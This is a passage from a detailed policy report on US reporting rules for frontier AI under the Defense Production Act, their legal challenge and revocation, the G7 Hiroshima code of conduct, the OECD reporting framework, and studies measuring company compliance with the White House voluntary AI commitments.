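On 11 September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to replace the single survey with regular reports. The main terms were:

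- A company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that it was carrying out or planned for the next six months.
- The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
- A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.
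- Biological models would have a separate survey.

The proposal's counting rules would also affect who had to report. Training included later fine-tuning as well as the main run, and a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one would get half the total.

The order lists three subjects for reports. Commerce's proposed rule adds a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models or to national security risks, and incorrectly describes it as mandated by the order. A question on almost any subject could have come under this heading, which would have given the bureau far more room than Parts A to C.

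Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The range is strangely wide, since Commerce had already surveyed the likely developers, though it may have wanted to avoid revealing their answers. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump took office, and it is unclear whether it ever formally withdrew the proposal.

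NIST had more success with its July deadline. On 26 July 2024, the day Apple signed the commitments, NIST published its companion guides on generative AI and secure software development. It also released a draft guide on managing the risk that people will misuse dual-use foundation models. This guide, the closest equivalent to the common testing method in section 4.1, was still a draft when Trump revoked the order, so Part C seems never to have moved beyond its interim list of four subjects. NIST's report on synthetic content followed in November 2024. Commerce's July 2024 report on open weights recommended that the government monitor the risks but did not call for immediate restrictions.

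Much of the work on testing took place at the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the order does not mention. Vice President Harris announced the institute in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and Commerce set it up inside NIST. AISI wrote the draft guide on misuse and arranged to test models, including under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It had no power to demand access to a model, so it depended on companies' cooperation. Compulsory reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

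### The legal dispute over the Defense Production Act

Opponents began attacking the reporting duty before the first survey went out. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican: "There's not a national emergency" on AI. The Washington Times (2024) reported in March that a House panel was divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power. At a House hearing, a member from South Carolina called this use of the Defense Production Act "executive overreach" and said it had "no logical sunset", since AI would not go away. She also cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general arguing that the reporting regime lacked legal authority.

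Ashley Mehra, then a student at Yale Law School, set out the fullest version of the objection for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) accepts that section 705 is broad but argues that it allows the president to collect information only to carry out the Act, and that the Act exists to secure the supply of goods and services for national defence. Presidents have used it to expand mining, build an oil pipeline and obtain ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and in her view the reports looked more like preparation for future regulation than a way to supply the military.

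Mehra also thought the order might fail in court. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of steel mills, the Supreme Court did not simply accept the president's view of his own powers. More recently, the court has developed the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Mehra suggested that the cost of compliance and the number of AI bills in state legislatures could bring the order under that doctrine.

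The president does not need an emergency to use the Act, because its purpose, as Mehra herself quotes it, is to meet defence requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defence several times, and the definition now includes the protection of physical and digital critical infrastructure.

Commerce answered the argument about supply by saying that the defence industry would need to build AI models into military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software. To plan for this, the government needed to know which companies could make such models, whether the models were reliable, whether an adversary could steal or disable them, and what an adversary might do with them. The Act expressly allows studies of industry's ability to support national defence, and Commerce presented the reports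 as a continuing study of this kind.

Mehra attributes too many aims to the reporting duty, which weakens her case. The passages she quotes on discrimination, job losses and the labelling of AI-made content come from the order's introduction and general principles. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and the reporting it requires concerns weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of weights. Her proposed lawful version of the order would require developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter hostile uses of AI, a heavier duty than reporting. The burden of reporting was also modest. At several hundred dollars an hour, 5,000 hours of paperwork would cost the whole industry around two million dollars a year, not counting any product delays.

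The duty's open-ended length is harder to defend. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, the government has mainly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries. A quarterly duty with no end date went beyond that practice, so the January 2024 survey was on firmer legal ground than the proposed rule. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024), a July memo for the same institute, still listed the Act first among the existing laws that looked particularly promising for overseeing AI. No court had ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

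In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would not allow the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which is far more coercive than the reporting power that Republicans had called overreach. He wrote that Biden's order would make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not apply to AI, but that it did not make every demand under the Act lawful.

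### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. The notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* used to contain the text of Biden's order and now contain Trump's. Section 5 of the new order required three senior White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

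The revocation ended the instruction to Commerce to collect reports, which was the main reason for the proposed rule, but left the underlying power in place. In its proposal, Commerce traced its authority under the Act to Executive Order 13603, which Obama signed in 2012 and which was not on Trump's list. A commerce secretary could in principle have sent AI developers another survey without a new presidential order. That power lasts only as long as the Act does, and according to Rozenshtein, Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026.

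The NIST documents had never been binding, so any company could still use them. But in July 2025, the administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan to revise its Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The budget office had already replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI with revised ones in April 2025.

AISI also survived, because the order had not created it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". He presented the change as a move away from regulation. The centre's new tasks were to serve as industry's main government contact for testing AI systems, evaluate national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign competitors' models. It stayed inside NIST and still relied on voluntary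 agreements with developers.

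## How the promises reached the G7 code of conduct

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the executive order, the G7 leaders issued an International Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Much of its wording matches the commitments. The code is voluntary because the G7 cannot make law, but no single president can revoke it. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part in its meetings.

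### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 had begun its own work on AI before any company made the commitments. Its *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which the digital ministers adopted at Takasaki in Japan on 30 April, has an annex on making different countries' tools for trustworthy AI work together. Three weeks later the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, called the Hiroshima AI process. Its subjects were to include copyright and disinformation, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, but the commitments mention neither.

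The Biden administration linked the commitments to the G7's Hiroshima Process as soon as it published them. In the introduction to the July document, the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". According to the fact sheet that AGORA reproduces, officials had already consulted 20 governments about the commitments. The list includes all six other G7 members but not the European Union. In *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, an opinion article from the following week, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wrote that over the coming weeks the United States would work through the Hiroshima Process "to expand and internationalise these commitments".

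On 7 September, 48 days after the first companies signed, the G7 digital ministers published ten draft principles for developers (G7, 2023). Each of the eight commitments had a counterpart among the ten, and the two additions covered risk management plans and international technical standards. The ministers said they were still considering copyright and data protection, which had become an eleventh item by the end of October.

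The G7 (2023) leaders' statement of 30 October had two attachments, a set of guiding principles and a longer code of conduct. The code builds on the principles and adds practical detail, according to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*. In December, G7 ministers included both documents in a wider framework. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, describes this framework as the first policy package of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed on.

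### The code beside the commitments

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains 11 actions, each with a heading and a few paragraphs of detail.

| Action in the G7 code | Nearest commitment | How close | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks at every stage | 1, red-teaming | Near-identical in most of its list of risks | Adds nuclear weapons, models that train other models, threats to democracy, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city |
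| 2. Deal with flaws, incidents and misuse after release | 4, rewards for reporting flaws | Near-identical phrase on bounties, weaker duty | Adds monitoring; makes bounties optional |
| 3. Report publicly on abilities, limits and uses | 6, public reports | Near-identical | Adds risks to human rights; omits the exception for findings too dangerous to publish |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | 2, information sharing | Close in parts | Adds the reporting of incidents |
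| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | None | New | |
| 6. Invest in security | 3, protecting weights | Near-identical on insider threats | Adds physical security, algorithms, servers and datasets |
| 7. Help users identify AI-made content | 5, labelling | Near-identical on provenance data | No longer limited to sound and images, but applies only "where technically feasible" |
| 8. Give priority to research on risks | 7, societal research | Looser | Adds safety, security, disinformation and environmental effects |
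| 9. Address the world's greatest challenges | 8, society's greatest challenges | Looser, with some shared phrases | Replaces cancer and cyber threats with global health and education |
| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | Parts of 2 and 5 | Mostly new | |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | A mention of privacy in 7 | New | |

The code's wording is closest to that of the commitments in the detail under the headings. The passages on cyberattacks share 27 consecutive words, including the reminder that such abilities "could also have useful defensive applications". They otherwise differ only in that the code has "offensive cyber capabilities" for "cyber capabilities" and "enable" for "aid". The passages on insider threats share 20 consecutive words, including the comparison with a company's "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The code's passage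 on weapons lists the same stages as commitment 1, in the same order: development, design, acquisition and use. The code omits the comma between "design" and "acquisition", which looks like a copying error.

Action 1 contains another leftover phrase, "organizations making these commitments", although nobody makes commitments in the code. A similar phrase, "companies making this commitment", begins most of the detailed passages in the July document, including the one on safety research that Action 1 adapts. This leftover is harder to explain unless the G7's drafters were editing a text that companies had signed.

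The code is often broader than the commitments. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems" and, unlike the July scope clause, names no model as a benchmark. It also covers design, deployment and use, whereas the commitments concentrate on testing and release. Ee and O'Brien criticised the commitments for leaving out AI-written text. Action 7 fills that gap, at least on paper, because it refers to AI-generated content in general. Action 5 partly fills another gap, the lack of a link between risk assessments and company decisions. Companies also addressed this gap in the Seoul commitments of May 2024.

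The code is also softer in places. Signatories had promised "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" in commitment 4. The G7 repeats the phrase but only encourages developers "to consider, for example," making it easier for outsiders to report flaws. A company could therefore follow action 2 by considering a bounty and deciding against it. Most of the other actions use "should" or "encouraged", often with the qualification "as appropriate". Under action 11, developers "should" comply with applicable law but are only encouraged to take appropriate measures on data quality, privacy and copyright.

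### Whether the commitments were the template

Three kinds of evidence support the claim that the G7 worked from the commitments. The shared wording is too long and specific to be a coincidence, and the White House published it more than three months before the code. The dates also fit. The Hiroshima Process began with a broad brief in May, before the commitments, and by September it had ten developer principles, eight of which matched them. Blinken and Raimondo had also announced in July that they would take the commitments to the G7.

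Other statements are weaker evidence. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, published on the day of the code's release, said that the code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July". Inflection had signed those commitments, so it was well placed to recognise the text, but it also had an interest in showing that its promises mattered abroad. The White House made a more modest claim in its September fact sheet, which said only that the commitments "complement" Japan's leadership of the process.

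The G7 also had other sources. The code refers to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. In July and August 2023 the OECD compiled a report for the G7 on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. According to the ministers' September statement, the report's main concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and security. The report is a likely source for much of what the code adds to the White House commitments, such as action 11 and the references to disinformation in actions 1 and 8. The European Commission presents the G7's guiding principles as joint work by the EU and the other G7 members, informed by a survey of stakeholders. The code also repeatedly uses the phrase "risk-based approach", which describes the organising idea of the EU's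 AI Act, then in its final negotiations.

The commitments can therefore fairly be called the template for eight of the code's 11 actions, especially the passages on red-teaming, public reports, insider threats and provenance data. That description does not fit the other three actions or the code's opening passages on human rights and democracy.

How the text got into the code is less certain, but American officials most likely offered it to the working group between late July and early September. The G7 has not published the group's drafts, so outsiders cannot see what Japan or the EU proposed, or which passages other governments resisted. The White House had also consulted Japan, Britain and the other G7 members on the commitments, and one of them may have suggested a phrase that later appeared in the code.

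### Signatories and addressees

Named companies made the White House commitments, so anyone can ask whether Meta or Microsoft kept a particular promise. The G7 addressed its code to any organisation developing advanced AI, including universities and public bodies. The leaders called on developers to commit to it, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen urged them to "sign and implement" it, according to VentureBeat. But the G7 had no procedure for signing. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* reported at the time that no list of signatories had been released. The EU's later code of practice for general-purpose AI does have named signatories.

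The G7's approach gave the code a wider reach than the White House commitments. It applied to Japanese telecoms companies, European start-ups and non-signatories such as xAI, as well as to the American companies that had met Biden. But a company could ignore the code without breaking a promise. Even a company that welcomed it, as Inflection did, had made no promise to a government and had no deadline for acting on it.

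The code has no expiry clause. The G7 describes it as guidance for use while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and as a "living document" that it will update. It also outlasted the change of American president. In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a roadmap on AI adoption in which they planned to use the results of the Hiroshima Process to build trust, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The center welcomed the process but told the G7 that voluntary commitments would not provide enough legal clarity to protect human rights.

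### The OECD reporting framework

Unlike the White House, the G7 promised in its code to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" with the OECD's help. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers assigned this work to the OECD. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft monitoring questionnaire that summer, and the OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025.

Companies helped design the questionnaire, as they had helped write the commitments. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the task force that advised on it included Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also included the French developer Mistral AI, Japanese companies, research institutes and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management.

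OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* lists the seven groups of questions, which cover the code's 11 actions:

- how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages risks and secures its information;
- what it reports publicly about its systems;
- how it governs AI internally and handles incidents;
- how it authenticates content and records its origin;
- what it invests in safety research;
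- how it uses AI for human and global interests.

An organisation must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. It is then listed publicly under the "HAIP brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from the listing if it gave inaccurate information or acted in a way that contradicts its report, but it would depend on someone else to discover the problem.

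Commitment 6 calls for a report on each significant new model, but under the OECD framework an organisation files one report a year on its practices as a whole. A developer that released five models in a year could describe its general approach to testing without giving the results for any of them.

### Who has filed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce were among the companies that had committed to take part in the OECD's framework for monitoring application of the G7 code by the time it launched, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The first deadline was 15 April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the 19 organisations in the first group, which included five of the six companies. Amazon, the sixth, filed in October.

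By the end of 2025 the OECD had published 25 reports. Nine came from Japan, which had started the process, and seven from the United States. The reporting organisations ranged from OpenAI to Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published another 31.

| White House signatory | 2025 report | Report published 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce | Yes | Yes |
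| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No |

Google is marked "probably" because one American entry in the 2026 list has no name. Google's 2025 entry also has no name, but the OECD confirmed elsewhere that it was Google's. Amazon's 2025 report was still less than a year old on 2 October 2026.

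Seven of the 16 signatories have reported to the OECD at least once. Meta's absence is the most striking, since it develops leading models and sat on the task force that advised on the reporting questions. Adobe and IBM have not reported either, though they belong to the Partners' Community, a group of organisations that support the Hiroshima Process. Inflection wrote in 2023 that it supported all 11 actions, but by the time the reporting framework opened, Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff. The signatories never agreed to report to the OECD, so failing to do so does not break a White House promise.

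The OECD has not applied the 12-month rule strictly. It published the first reports from OpenAI, Microsoft and Salesforce on 15 April 2025, and lists their second reports under the third quarter of 2026, at least 14 months later. All three were probably waiting for a new version of the questionnaire, which the OECD began testing in March 2026.

### What the filings contained

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analysed all 20 reports filed by then, although the OECD's website now gives the number analysed as 25. In the accompanying press release, the OECD (2025) concluded that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. The analysis relies on what companies chose to describe in their own reports, so it cannot show how well their methods work.

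The less flattering findings are more informative, because companies had little reason to exaggerate them. The OECD's early review of the first 19 reports found that only a few large technology companies had led the adoption of watermarks and cryptographic records of origin, while many others simply told users they were dealing with an AI system. Companies that sell to consumers often published model cards, but those that sell to other businesses tended to share such information privately with clients. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent. Large companies focused on risks to society, such as bias or large-scale misuse, and smaller ones on risks in their own industry.

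The reports are also difficult to compare. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) attributed their wide variation partly to the unstructured questionnaire. He also noted that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, which suggests they were not treating the G7 code as their main guide. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) concluded that the framework's flexibility allowed many kinds of organisation to take part but limited how far their reports could be compared. The study lists a 10-page report from the Japanese company ABEJA, an 18-page report from Hitachi and a 23-page report from Amazon.

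Some of the variation arose because companies did not know what the OECD wanted. According to the OECD's summary of feedback, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, some asked whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy, and others whether to answer as developers or as users of someone else's model. Some saw the report as diplomacy, and others as a way to inform clients or to show that they were ready for future regulation. Preparing it required departments to agree on terms and responsibilities. Many companies said this preparation was as valuable as publishing the report, but outsiders can see little of that benefit.

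### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's presidency of the G7. It gives model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI the questions most relevant to each, which should reduce some of the confusion over roles. The OECD (2026) also simplified the form for small companies and updated it for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, but it still does not verify the answers.

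By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, but fewer than half of them were among the 31 whose reports were published on 2 October. Nine of the 31 were French, compared with none in 2025, so the host government's encouragement probably mattered. Most of the newcomers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt, were not frontier developers. The wider membership makes the framework less useful for tracking the White House signatories, because the OECD designed the changes mainly to attract smaller organisations, and Meta, Apple and Nvidia still had not filed. The OECD's next analysis is to cover reports submitted by 1 September 2026.

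## How compliance has been measured, and the overall scores

No government body was responsible for checking whether companies kept the White House commitments, and the OECD's reporting framework concerns the G7 code. Academics and journalists have checked compliance instead. The most complete attempt is a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford.

### From eight promises to 480 scores

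The commitments do not define compliance, so Wang and colleagues quoted 30 passages from the text and wrote a yes-or-no test for each. For example, companies had promised to empower "trust and safety teams". Only Google and Inflection passed the test for this promise, which required a company's documents to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

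The researchers had to score 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. They first collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards, policies and bug bounty pages. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything the company had done on each indicator since the beginning of 2023, and read the documents it found. They accepted only what companies had published about themselves, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could affect its score by deciding what to publish.

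Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the pairs if each scorer had answered yes about as often as in the final scores. The researchers attributed the disagreements mainly to the commitments' vague wording and the uneven detail in companies' documents.

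Each indicator is worth one point, so a promise with more indicators counts for more. For example, public reporting has seven indicators, while rewards for reporting flaws have two. The study's average is 53.3%, but it would be 49% if the eight promises had equal weight.

### The scores

| Company | Signed | Frontier Model Forum member | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83.3% |
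| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50.0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 | 46.7% |
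| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 12 | 40.0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13.3% |

All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 also reported their models' capabilities, which companies have a commercial reason to publish anyway. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Apple signed only five months before the study's cut-off date of 31 December 2024, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others.

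Different versions of the study give different averages. The abstract Wang and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gives 52%. The abstract in the proceedings of an AI ethics conference gives 54%, although the paper's results section gives 53.3%. The longer version of September 2025 also gives 53.3%, which matches the 256 out of 480 points in its grid of individual scores. The table above uses that grid.

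The same version also contains a list of company scores that averages only 52.5%, because Palantir and Scale AI are at 36.7% each. The list leaves out three points that Palantir has in the scoring grid for protecting model weights. Palantir received those points automatically because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. It probably received none of them in an earlier round of scoring, which would also explain why the average for weight security is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. The list also leaves out a point for Scale AI for sharing information with other companies. Scale AI has that point in the grid but not in the detailed notes on the company. These discrepancies are too small to affect the study's main findings.

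### Why the July signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for all other companies. Both comparisons divide the companies in nearly the same way, because the Forum's six members at the time were all the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, level with the lowest of the September group. The early signatories that scored high were therefore all large developers of frontier models.

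Wang and colleagues suggest that the July signatories scored higher because the commitments suited their businesses better. The drafting history supports this explanation, since officials had worked out the text with those companies, some of which were already following some of the commitments. If the promises changed how companies behaved, the July signatories might instead have scored higher because they took the promises more seriously or had more time. Time is an unlikely reason, since the two groups signed less than two months apart and both had more than 15 months before the cut-off.

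The scoring also slightly favours Forum members because membership counted as evidence for two indicators, one on sharing information with other companies and one on belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. This accounts for at most 6.7 points of the 33.7-point gap. Frontier developers also tend to publish long reports with their models, which gives scorers more evidence to assess.

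The study cannot show how much the promises contributed to the scores. Nobody scored the companies in July 2023, so there is no baseline, and the study has no control group of developers that did not sign, such as xAI or Mistral. The search went back to January 2023, so companies could earn points for things they had done before signing, such as the bug bounty OpenAI launched in April 2023. Other points reflect new conduct, since neither the Forum nor the agreements that let the AI Safety Institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models existed when the companies signed. But those agreements may owe more to the government's creation of the institute than to the promises.

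### Disclosure and conduct

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, even if it was keeping the promise in private. Silence is not a breach, except on commitment 6, the promise of public reports, and a company may have good reasons to stay silent. For example, a detailed account of how it guards its model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies could disclose more without harming their security, since every weight-security indicator was met by at least one company. Their scores are best read as a measure of how much of its compliance a company makes public.

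Some zeros reflect strict scoring criteria. Adobe red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but got no point for it because its documents did not make clear which risks it had tested for. The system card for OpenAI's o1 model described several safety problems, but OpenAI got no point for reporting limitations because the researchers did not consider the description comprehensive.

Elsewhere the scoring was lenient. Eight signatories, half the total, had no models that produced sound or images, yet all received full marks on labelling. Together with Palantir's three points for weight security, about 35 points were awarded for promises that did not apply. Leaving out those questions would lower the average to about 50%. Half of Palantir's 14 points were for promises that did not apply to it. The researchers scored Scale AI, like Palantir, on a software platform rather than a model, but gave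 it no automatic points for weight security. Equal treatment would have raised its score from 40% to 50%.

The study scores rewards for reporting flaws more strictly than the text of the commitment requires. Commitment 4 lets a company either set up a new scheme or add AI systems to an existing one, but the study treats the two options as separate indicators. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each took one option, which satisfies the commitment as written, but received half marks.

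The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, regardless of which version of the commitments it had signed, so Inflection may have lost points on a model outside the July scope clause. The scores also depend on which model was treated as the flagship. For Google the researchers used Gemini 1.0, although Google had released newer Gemini models by the end of 2024, and for Microsoft they used Phi-4, a small model.

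Companies' own accounts do not resolve these doubts. By the time of the study, eight of the 16 had published material on how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with it. Meta, for example, counted its public reports on its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments and what it has done about them, but stressed that the page does not prove compliance. They recommended that companies making future commitments report on each one, for example six months after signing.

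### What journalists found in 2024

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review reviewed the July signatories' progress on the first anniversary of the commitments. She asked all seven companies what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, public reporting and the reporting of flaws by outsiders. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, a summary of her article, describes the progress as welcome "with big caveats" and adds that it was not clear what the commitments had changed. Heikkilä could ask about practices the companies had not published, but she relied on what they told her and covered fewer than half of the eventual signatories.

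Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, gave a harsher assessment, which the school published. She saw some good practices in how companies handled their own products, but thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and protecting rights.

At about the same time, the newsletter Transformer relied on outside researchers and press reports, evidence that the compliance study later excluded. It concluded that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The newsletter and the study contradict each other on OpenAI's bug bounty. The study, by Wang and colleagues, gave OpenAI a point for expanding its bounty to cover problems with its models, citing an OpenAI document from 2023. Transformer reported in mid-2024 that the bounty excluded such problems. OpenAI could have changed its policy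 later in 2024, but a 2023 document would not show that.

The quality of testing is even harder to capture with a yes-or-no indicator. Transformer repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The study gave OpenAI full marks on red-teaming. The two findings are compatible because the study scored a later model, o1, and its indicators do not cover how long the red team had or whether the team's results could delay a launch. Chris Painter of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, told Transformer that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

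### Evidence since the order's revocation

The compliance study's evidence ends 20 days before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, so it cannot show whether the signatories kept their promises after the White House lost interest in the commitments. Nobody appears to have rescored all 16 companies with later evidence.

The nearest substitute is a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, according to the press release *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The July 2026 edition, *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), covers nine and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, partly through a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then grade each company in each area, and the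 institute averages their grades.

None of the index's 37 indicators is about the White House commitments themselves, but several overlap with them, including those on tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, bug bounties, watermarking and user privacy. The protection of model weights has no indicator of its own. The index covers only four of the 16 signatories and leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Adobe and Palantir, among others.

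| Company | Compliance study, evidence to December 2024 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C+ | C |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 76.7% | C | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | D | D+ |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score higher than Meta on both measures. OpenAI's lower grade in 2026 does not show that it broke a White House promise, because the panel also judged matters such as company structure and plans for controlling far more capable systems. The Future of Life Institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use that year, so the two editions are not fully comparable.

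Some of the institute's detailed findings are more useful for tracking the commitments. In 2026, it credited OpenAI with strong outside testing and Google DeepMind with strong watermarking. It also found that Meta's bug bounties covered catastrophic risks, an apparent improvement on the exclusions Transformer reported in 2024.

Unlike the compliance study, the index also includes companies that never signed. The four signatories averaged 2.07 out of 4.3, and the other five companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) averaged 0.64. Every signatory placed above all of the others. This is weak evidence that signing made a difference, because three of the five are Chinese and the signatories include the companies that had done the most safety work before the commitments existed.

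The institute is not a neutral judge either, because two of its indicators reward companies for answering its own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. This matters more for the overall grades than for findings a reader can check against published documents, such as the scope of a bug bounty.

The most widely reported finding in the Future of Life Institute's index is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. These pledges were separate from the White House commitments, which contain no promise to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggests that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement for it. The finding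 also shows that the same companies will revise public safety pledges when competition makes them a disadvantage, which is a reason not to assume that their conduct in 2024 continued.

Wang and colleagues published their search scripts, sources, scoring rules and reasons for every score, so another team could repeat the study with current documents.

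## Testing models before release and publishing the results

Under commitments 1, 2 and 6, a company releasing a model tests it, tells other companies and governments what it has learned about the risks, and publishes a report. A company that does little testing will have few findings to share, and the public can judge the tests only from the report.

### Red-teaming before July 2023

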